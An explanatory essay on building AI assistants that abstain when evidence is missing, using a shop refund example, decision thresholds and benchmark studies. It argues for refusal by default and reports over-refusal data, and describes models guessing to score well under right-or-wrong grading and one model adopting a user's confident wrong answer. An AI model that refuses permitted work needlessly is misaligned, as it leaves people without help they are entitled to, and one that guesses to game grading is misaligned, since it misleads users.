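# Building AI systems that decline to answer or act when evidence is missing

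## What it means for a system to refuse by default

A system that refuses by default gives no answer and takes no action until it has evidence for that particular answer or action. Language models, by contrast, often produce plausible answers to questions they have no information about, and companies now build them into customer-service assistants, search tools and programs that move money. Most of the work of building a system that refuses by default goes into the program around the model, because that program decides what reaches the customer.

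Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant whether the shop can refund charge C2. The assistant searches the payment records and finds nothing under C2. It does find the shop's refund policy and a different charge, C1, for $49.99.

Suppose a model writes "Yes, charge C2 qualifies for a refund" when no record of C2 exists. In one design, the program sends whatever the model writes straight to the customer, so the customer reads this unsupported claim. In another design, the program accepts a statement about a charge only if the statement includes the identifier of a record for that charge, and it looks up the record before sending anything. The model has no record of C2 to cite, so the program instead tells the customer that the shop could not find the charge and that a member of staff will look into it.

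### Terms and parts

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the evidence is missing or insufficient. Researchers disagree about whether the term also covers safety refusals. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals on grounds of harm. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) limits abstention to cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. It defines a safety refusal as declining a harmful or disallowed request even when the model could comply. The narrower definition of abstention suits system design better because the two problems have different remedies. Finding the missing evidence would let a system answer where it had abstained, but no evidence would make a request for bomb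 instructions acceptable. From here on, "refusal" on its own means abstention.

Evidence is something the system can point to and check, such as a retrieved passage, a database record, a tool's result or a proof. The model's own confidence does not qualify, however well founded it may be. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, where knowledge from training may help a model interpret a document but does not license an answer. An unsupported answer is one given without evidence, and it can still be true. In their example, a notice about a room change supports an answer if it names the new room, but if it confirms only that the move took place, repeating the old room is unsupported. A fabrication is a concrete value or claim, such as a refund date, that the model supplies when the input contains none.

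A gate is a check outside the model's text that blocks an answer or action until stated conditions hold. The lookup in the shop's stricter design is a gate.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) links invented facts to training, in which a model always has to guess the next word. The sentence "I could not find that charge" is generated from token probabilities like any other text, and this process does not include checking a payment database.

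A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction telling the model to say so when it cannot find a charge. Training makes models likely to follow such text. The instruction makes a compliant reply more probable, but it does not prevent the system from sending a reply that ignores it.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents, puts the results into the model's input and has the model write its answer from them. The model goes on to write an answer even if a search for C2 returns nothing, or returns something that only looks relevant, like the record of C1.

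Structured output replaces free prose with named fields that other software can read. A schema is a machine-readable description of those fields and their permitted values. If a schema requires a field called "refundable" to be true or false, the system has no valid way to report that the charge can't be found. Adding an escape value, such as "insufficient_evidence", lets the system report this.

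Tool calls let a model act as well as write. The model names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a refund function with C2 and an amount, and the surrounding program runs it. Some calls only read information. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consequential actions" for calls that change application state or have effects outside the application. The C2 case comes from its example of a duplicate charge. A shop can correct a wrong statement about C2 more easily than it can recover money refunded by mistake.

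### The principle and its price

A system that refuses by default gives no answer and takes no action unless it has evidence for every fact the answer or action depends on and a check outside the model has confirmed that evidence.

Lin and colleagues formally define the evidence requirement for actions. An action a is supported if and only if the agent has established every fact in R(a), the set of facts that a requires, before a takes place. For the refund, R(a) contains three facts: that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that it is for the requested amount. The record of C1 establishes none of them, even if C1 was also for $49.99. If the agent never checked these facts, the refund is unsupported even if it was due. For answers, Li and colleagues use a variable s, which is 1 when the supplied text contains sufficient correct support and 0 when it does not.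 The desired output is the answer when s = 1 and the words "Insufficient information" when s = 0. Neither rule depends on the system's confidence.

A system should refuse whenever nothing specifically causes it to answer or act. Refusing should take no extra step, require no unusually candid model, and bring the builder no penalty. In many assistants, refusing is instead harder than answering, and the burden can fall on any of four parties.

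- The model meets it in training, where common scoring rules reward a lucky guess above an admission of ignorance.
- The developer meets it as extra work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent, meaning a model that works through tools, typically has access to every tool whether or not the task needs it. Providers advise switching tools on only as needed, which makes restraint a manual job.
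- The operator, the company that runs the assistant, pays staff to pick up whatever the assistant declines.
- The user sees a refusal immediately but has to check a confident answer to learn that it was wrong. tianpan.co's *Calibrated Abstention*, a practitioner's blog post, contends that thumbs-down ratings therefore collect on refusals. That is opinion, though a plausible one.

The operator's costs are the easiest to observe, and they are changing. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, a customer-service software company, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which removes one reason to keep humans out. The same article describes AB 1609, a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with revenue above $500 million will have 15 minutes to connect the customer to a human or schedule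 a return call, and fines run up to $5,000 per violation. Because a refusal that strands the customer could lead to a fine, these companies will need people available to take over when the system refuses.

A company may also have to pay damages if its chatbot invents an answer and a customer sues. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had suggested to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not permit. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, which CTV News put at $650.88. That amount is not much of a deterrent by itself.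 The case may not even involve a language model, since the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, according to *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan.

### Permission rather than exclusion

Computer security calls this kind of design fail-safe defaults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for controlling who may use stored information, and credits it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access at the outset, and the system identifies the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to allow access by default and try to identify the conditions for refusing it.

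Their argument concerns what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse people who should get in, and their complaints quickly expose the fault. A faulty exclusion mechanism tends to let in people who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same difference applies to the shop's assistant. If the record lookup breaks in the stricter design, refund answers stop and the support queue fills up. If the shop relies instead on a filter to catch bad answers, the ones it misses are hard to notice because they look just like good ones.

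Railways had learned a version of this earlier, after a fatal accident. On the Great Northern Railway in the 1870s, signals normally stood at "clear", and a signalman moved them to "danger" to protect a train. A counterweight would raise the arm to danger if the wire broke. But in a blizzard at Abbots Ripton on 21 January 1876, snow weighed down the arms and wires, and the signals kept showing clear when signalmen set their levers to danger. An express ran into a coal train at full speed, a second express hit the wreckage, and thirteen people died. The inquiry recommended keeping signals normally at danger, so that a stuck signal would be unlikely to show a false clear. Later electrical signals apply the same idea to power. A relay needs current to show green, so a broken wire or flat battery turns the signal red.

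The position paper *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying established security principles to language-model agents. The case for fail-safe defaults depends on how well the analogy between agents and conventional computer systems holds. The analogy is strongest for situations nobody considered in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that some objects in a large system will get inadequate attention, and a support assistant will certainly receive questions its developer never imagined. The analogy also applies to another principle on their list, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. They were wary of systems that remember the result of an old check, and an assistant that relies on last week's lookup of C2 runs the same risk.

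Refusing by default protects against missing evidence but does little against bad evidence that looks good. A system can check definitively whether a named user appears on an access list, but whether a passage supports a sentence is a judgement, and the check can get it wrong. Railway signals have a similar problem. If a stray live wire touches the relay's wire, the signal can show green although nothing has authorised it. Attaching a record about one thing to an answer about another has much the same effect.

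The larger difficulty is that a missing answer can do harm, whereas a stopped train is usually safe. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a New Yorker's complaint that a pharmacy's automated phone system made it very hard to leave a message, so anyone with an insurance or dosage problem had to go there in person or give up on the prescription. The safe state can also depend on where a person is. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes an emergency exit as a physical fail-safe default because it keeps outsiders out but lets insiders leave in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder counted "unauthorized denial of use" among the three kinds of security violation, and they presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Over-refusal, which is abstaining when the evidence is sufficient, is therefore also an error.

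Refusing when evidence is missing is not always correct. Lin and colleagues require "investigated non-action", meaning that the agent must complete the relevant investigation before it stops. An assistant that declines the C2 question without searching for C2 avoids a false answer but has no grounds for refusing.

### Three separate claims

People who recommend refusal by default often run together three claims about ability, default and enforcement. Each can be true without the next.

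The ability claim is that a system should be able to abstain. Some designers leave this option out. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes agents that decide how bets on real events turned out. The output format forced each agent to answer YES or NO. Some agents correctly recognised that their evidence held only forecasts and no observed outcome, but they still had to pick a side. The system accepted unanimous votes automatically, so three matching guesses could settle a question. The paper proposes letting agents abstain, so that two abstentions and one YES would go to further review.

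The default claim is stronger than the ability claim because it requires the system to abstain unless something overrides that default. Adding "insufficient_evidence" to a list of options gives the model the ability to abstain but doesn't make abstention the default, since the model still has to choose that option. A default can also exist inside the model. Anthropic found a circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to state that it has too little information. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit. This works for the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it misfires when the model recognises a name and knows nothing else about the person. The model may then invent the rest, because recognising the name suppressed the circuit even though it gave the model no evidence for an answer. A model that has seen thousands of refund conversations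 could likewise find the C2 question familiar and answer it without evidence.

The enforcement claim is that the default should be set outside the prompt, in code that the model's wording cannot override. One reason is that wording can change behaviour substantially. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier assistant turn cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points in one model, Gemma, when the evidence was neutral. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, enforces the default with a gate that does not rely on the language model's judgement. The gate returns ACCEPT only when every required check passes, REJECT when a check proves a violation, and ABSTAIN when a required check cannot finish or no check applies to the claim. Abstaining when no check applies is a fail-safe default, because it withholds approval from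 claims that nobody anticipated.

Someone can accept the ability claim everywhere and the default claim only where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The enforcement claim also requires a condition that a program can test, such as whether a record of C2 exists. Nobody can write such a test for "Which of these jackets would suit a wedding?", so a gate that required one would block every answer to that question.

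## Deciding when a refusal is worth more than an answer

Whether a system should answer or refuse depends on the value of a right answer, the harm done by a wrong one and the harm done by a refusal. Given figures for all three, a designer can calculate the minimum probability of being right at which the system should answer.

### The correctness threshold

Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention −a. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

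p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores −a whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore the better choice when p(1 + L) − L is greater than −a, which rearranges to

p > (L − a)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. If abstaining carries no penalty, it simplifies to L/(1 + L), so an error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Penalizing abstention lowers the threshold, for example to 0.85 when L = 9 and a = 0.5. If the penalty for abstaining is larger than the penalty for an error, the threshold falls below zero and the system should always answer.

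The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, a choice researchers now call the reject option. The usual form of Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and c to a rejection, and the system answers only when p exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for a threshold of 0.8. Setting c = (1 + a)/(1 + L) turns Chow's rule into the formula above.

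Chow's rule assumes that p is known, but a language model's confidence is only an estimate from data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, cautions against using the rule with such estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which reports results on remote-sensing images, shows that when the probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

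The rule doesn't need an exact p, though. With c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A check for evidence can therefore replace an estimate of p for each answer. The shop from the earlier example only needs to know that answers with a matching payment record are right often enough to send and that answers without one are not. It can measure both rates by marking a sample of past answers.

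### A thousand questions

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 questions. The system finds evidence for 800 of them, and the model answers 95% of these correctly. It finds none for the other 200, and the model guesses correctly 20% of the time. Each wrong answer loses 9 points, and each abstention loses half a point.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
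| Always answer | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | −1,000 |
| Abstain when evidence is missing | 760 | 40 | 200 | 76% | +300 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | −500 |

The 200 guesses account for the whole gap between −1,000 and +300. They produce 40 right answers and 160 wrong ones, for a total of −1,400, whereas abstaining on them totals −100. Because of these guesses, the shop would be better off switching the assistant off than letting it answer everything.

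Abstaining only when evidence is missing is the best of the three policies for any wrong-answer penalty L between 0.875 and 29, so the shop needs only a rough estimate of L, which was set to 9 here. On the 200 questions without evidence, guessing and abstaining break even when 40 − 160L = −100, so at L = 0.875. Above that, the shop should abstain on those questions. An answer with evidence scores 0.95 − 0.05L on average, which drops below the −0.5 for abstaining once L passes 29. Beyond that point, staff should handle every question.

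The penalty matters more for judging over-refusal. At L = 9, each needless refusal of a supported question loses 1 point and each guess the gate stops saves 6.5, so the gate is still a net gain with six needless refusals for every guess it stops. At L = 1, a needless refusal loses 1.4 points and a stopped guess saves only 0.1, so one needless refusal cancels the benefit of stopping 14 guesses. A gate that often refuses needlessly could therefore be worth using for refunds but not for questions about opening hours.

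This argument assumes that models guess badly when evidence is missing. But a model can name the capital of France correctly almost every time without a document, so under the formula it should answer. The argument therefore supports requiring evidence only where unsupported answers are often wrong, or where nobody can tell which of them are wrong. The status of a customer's charge is a clear case, because the model can't know it without looking it up.

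### Accuracy sets the penalty to zero

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so L and a are both 0, which makes the threshold 0 too. By this measure, the guessing assistant beats the careful one by 80% to 76%, because 40 of its guesses happened to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that if a grader awards only 1 or 0, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

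OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was more accurate, but its 2 extra right answers per 100 questions came with 49 extra wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the newer model ranks higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

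Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so it matters how common this kind of grading is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that four popular leaderboards featured in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, which asks models to repair real software, a broken repair and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but it probably still favours guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented details gets 5 or 6. Some developers publish scores that penalise errors, such as a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which amounts to L = 1.

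Grading explains why guessing survives later training, but Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong guesses themselves to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Strangers' birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The argument uses a statistical result, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. The key step in the proof, given in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is to treat an answer missing from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, since nothing the model learned can depend on it.

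The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the statistics of their training text, as pretraining encourages. It doesn't make invented facts inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would invent nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, points out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The shop's assistant is in that position when it finds no record of charge C2.

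### Stating the price in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about the penalty for errors, which many testers have applied without disclosing. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if not. National exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT used open rubrics, with the penalty for wrong answers printed in the instructions.

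An open rubric can take either of two equivalent forms. One subtracts L points for an error and gives nothing for abstaining. The other gives nothing for an error and t = L/(1 + L) points for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 becomes 75% credit for declining to answer. In both forms, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. Stating this threshold makes models easier to compare. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one are each best under some penalty, so neither is better overall. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every setting by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high.

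Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four frontier models in February 2026 to see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard. The safeguard was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know". Each cell in the table below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

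| Model | Rubric unstated, L = 0 | Rubric unstated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

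The scores in the column for an unstated rubric with L = 0 are ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers them for every model. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. When the rubric is stated, the check raises all four models' scores at both penalties.

The gap between the two unstated columns equals the share of wrong answers, so the check's effect can be calculated. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions and right answers from 71 to 61. Giving up 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones is worthwhile once L exceeds about 0.5, if abstaining carries no penalty. For the other three models, the break-even L is between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. If each abstention loses half a point, Gemini's break-even L rises to about 1.3, so whether the check is worth using depends on a as well as L.

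At L = 0 with a stated rubric, the researchers instructed the model never to abstain, so they replaced the check with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column come from having a second attempt and don't measure the value of abstaining.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, even though the questions included the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

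Smaller models seem to make even less use of the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Moon then gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1.

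Frontier models do better than this, but an operator who has worked out the right L still can't rely on writing it into the prompt. Open rubrics are more convincing for testing models than for controlling them.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so closed rubrics are closer to real use. They add that the value of an answer depends on the setting, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. They also note that sorting every reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...", which are often what a person would want.

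### Putting figures on L and a

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call penalties based on real-world harm impractical for a public benchmark, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. An operator is better placed to set such penalties, since it runs one application and knows something about its customers.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express these costs in dollars. Their price of error is what the organisation running the system would pay to avoid one mistake, and their price of abstention is what it would pay to avoid one unanswered query. They suggest that an error probably costs over $100 in medical note-taking and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search engine. If running costs and delays are small, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the price of abstention to the price of error, which is Chow's rule in dollars.

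Their worked example estimates the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. They assume an average payout of $500,000, one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two-thirds of suits, and one wrong diagnosis in every 100. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 therefore leads to a suit, so the average cost is $500,000 divided by 1,500, or $333. This is a sensible estimate of what errors cost the clinic in lawsuits, but a very poor measure of their total harm, because it leaves out the harm that the other 1,499 wrong diagnoses can do to patients.

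The shop can do a similar calculation, here with invented figures. Suppose a correct automated answer saves $4 of staff time, which counts as 1 point. When the assistant abstains, the shop saves nothing and staff spend an extra $2 worth of time reading the conversation and calming the customer, so a = 0.5. A wrong answer leads on average to $16 of complaint handling. One wrong answer in ten also loses a customer worth $200, which adds an average of $20 per error. The total is $36, or 9 points, so L = 9. These values of a and L match those in the thousand-question example and give a threshold of 0.85. In that example, answering everything would lose the shop $4,000, while abstaining when evidence is missing would earn it $1,200.

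Those figures cover only what the shop pays. Other people bear some of the costs:

| Cost | Counts towards | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time on questions the assistant hands over | a | Operator |
| Waiting for a person, or giving up | a | Customer |
| Handling complaints and correcting records | L | Operator |
| Compensation and damages | L | Operator, if the customer complains or sues |
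| Losses that nobody traces to the wrong answer | L | Customer or a third party |

Suppose a wrong answer also costs the customer an average of $24 in lost time and missed refunds. L rises to 15 and the threshold to about 0.91. But if waiting for a member of staff after a refusal costs the customer $4, a rises to 1.5 and the threshold drops to about 0.84, slightly below where it started. An operator that counts its customers' losses from errors but not from refusals will make its system too cautious.

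Law can move these costs from the customer to the operator. Air Canada had to pay damages for a wrong answer, and California's fines for failing to connect customers to a person will cover some refusals. Without such rules, the operator has a financial reason to set both L and a too low, and the formula doesn't show which it has understated more.

The shop will also need more than one value of L. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs it only $4, then L = 1, and with a = 0.5 the threshold is 0.25. An answer about opening hours with a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth sending, but an answer about a refund needs an 85% chance.

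## Asking the model to abstain: what prompts and training achieve

The easiest way to make a system refuse is to tell the model to. A shop could add a sentence to its assistant's system prompt telling it to decline when the payment records don't contain the charge, without changing the rest of the program. This can work very well, and in one direct comparison it worked better than an external gate.

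### An instruction against a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested four set-ups on three older OpenAI models. In the first, the models simply answered. In the second, a system prompt told them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The third replaced that instruction with a gate that could block an answer after the model produced it. The fourth used both, and withheld the answer if the model declined or the gate blocked it.

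The test had 50 questions, ten for each of five evidence conditions. In one condition, the supplied text contained the answer, so the model should give it. The model should abstain in the other four, where the text was empty or lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text covered the right topic but left out the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The table gives the share of correct responses, including correct abstentions.

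| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

With the two stronger models, the gate added no benefit to the instruction. The instruction produced only one error with each model, a refusal to answer a question whose text contained the answer. The gate avoided that error, but with each model it let through answers to seven of the ten questions with contradictory sources. The models had picked one source and stuck to it, and the gate could not detect the other. A model that has read both sources and been told to abstain can detect the contradiction.

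A second test supports the gate. It worked about equally well with all three models, while the instruction's effect depended on the model. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, and supplied no text, so abstaining was always correct. Without an instruction or a gate, all three models answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate blocked 99 of GPT-4o's answers, 98 of GPT-4o-mini's and all 100 of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

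Hintsanen tested only ten questions per condition, so a single error moves the result by ten percentage points, and used only one wording of the instruction. The combined set-up also needs about 22 model calls per question, which would be hard to justify for most customer-service assistants.

### An average is not a requirement

Hintsanen's gate calculates a "support deficit",

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

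and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. A measures self-consistency: the model answers three times, and A is the share of answers that agree with the majority. P is the overlap in words between the answer and the answer to a rephrased version of the question. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text, and is 0 if there is no text. An answer therefore passes when A + P + C is at least 1.35.

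Only C relates to evidence, and high values of A and P can offset a low C. If a guess has no source but comes out identically every time, A and P are both 1 and C is 0, so S is 0.33 and the guess passes. When there is no source, the gate blocks an answer only if A + P is below 1.35.

That makes the result on the 100 questions without text harder to interpret. C was 0 for all of them, so only unstable answers can have triggered the gate. Some of that instability may come from the crude measure of overlap. Two paragraphs that give the same answer in different words share few words, so P is low whether or not the model is guessing. One-word answers that agree would overlap completely, so a model that gave the same wrong date each time would pass the gate. The near-perfect blocking rate might therefore fall if the answers were short.

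The shop's example is worse. Suppose the model writes "Yes, charge C2 qualifies for a refund" every time. Its content words are roughly "charge", "C2", "qualifies" and "refund". The refund policy and the record of C1 could easily contain all of them except "C2", the only one that matters. C would then be 0.75 and S would be 0.08, far below the cut-off.

Hintsanen suggests learning the weights from data instead of weighting the three signals equally. This has limited benefit, because even if C counted for 60% of the total, a perfectly stable answer would still pass if about 8% of its words appeared in the supplied text.

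A gate that refuses by default would let the system answer only if it has found a record or passage that supports the claim and the answer is also consistent enough. It would block an answer without such evidence, however consistent the answer was.

The method depends on how the system decides E, and word overlap is not an adequate test. On the questions with contradictory sources, the answers that passed had A of at least 0.67, P of at least 0.46 and C of at least 0.26, which add up to just over 1.35. Requiring some overlap would not have blocked them, because one of the sources contained the answer. Hintsanen proposes a separate check for disagreement between sources.

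### How wording changes abstention

An operator who relies on an instruction to abstain must also word it well. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the correct option, so that abstaining was the only sensible response. To rule out ignorance, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was present. They tried three instructions. The first stated only the scoring rule, under which a wrong choice lost a point and abstaining scored zero. The second added advice about uncertainty. The third told the model to abstain if none of the listed options was valid.

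The table shows how often four of the models picked a wrong option anyway.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Advice about uncertainty | "No valid option" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |

General advice about uncertainty helped some models and made others worse. Naming the exact problem helped every model in the comparison, but all of them still chose wrong options some of the time, including GPT-5 (10%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (19%). Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. This doesn't count heavily against the models, because any penalty is reason enough to abstain when no option is right.

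The instruction that worked best described the trap in advance, but operators can only describe traps they have anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same weakness in access controls that list what to forbid.

Abstention also depends on the rest of the conversation, which the operator doesn't write. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* put each model's earlier wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the right answer. The fall in Gemma's abstention under a confident earlier answer, mentioned above, looks worse when the results are compared question by question. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When it contained a confident wrong answer, Gemma adopted that answer on 160 of those questions.

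When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, another model, gpt-oss-120b, did the opposite and abstained 41.3 percentage points more often. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because a reply that declined to confirm the claim could count as an abstention. But the user's insistence also made the model abstain more when the passages did contain the answer, raising its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3% and lowering its accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%. A third model, Nemotron, abstained on fewer than 1% of questions with the unhelpful passages, averaged over all the wordings, so there was hardly any abstention for the wording to affect.

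### Is the model reporting uncertainty?

Abstention that changes this much with wording may not reflect what the model knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", first with only those two choices and then with "Unknown" as a third. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it about a third of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. When the researchers removed the third choice and repeated the questions for which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% of them right.

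Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate the form of abstention. The random-word result is striking, but one model explained that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests it had worked out what a third option was for. The 66% also needs careful interpretation, because a model would get that score on true-or-false questions by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Abstaining on such questions lowers the score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. But under the shop's figures for refunds, where an answer needs an 85% chance of being right, abstaining on all of them would be correct.

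The models' written reasoning provides better evidence of imitation. A separate program read the reasoning and judged that the model had reached the correct answer in about 41% of the cases where it chose "Unknown".

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present the strongest case on the other side in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and measured each model's confidence in its answers. They then asked again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other predictors they tested, including the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant material. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they raised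 its confidence signal and more when they lowered it.

Both findings can be true. Confidence may drive abstention while the prompt sets how much confidence the model needs before it answers. An extra option, or the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" that Kumaran and colleagues used in their prompt, would then raise this threshold for every question, including those the model could have answered. The threshold also differs between models for no obvious reason. Kumaran and colleagues dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

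Even a faithful report of a model's confidence is the wrong basis for deciding when to abstain, because a model can be confident without knowing the answer. Anthropic's experiments on the default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described earlier, show how this can happen. Asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model declined because it didn't recognize the name. When the researchers artificially activated the features that normally signal a known answer, the model named an apparently random sport.

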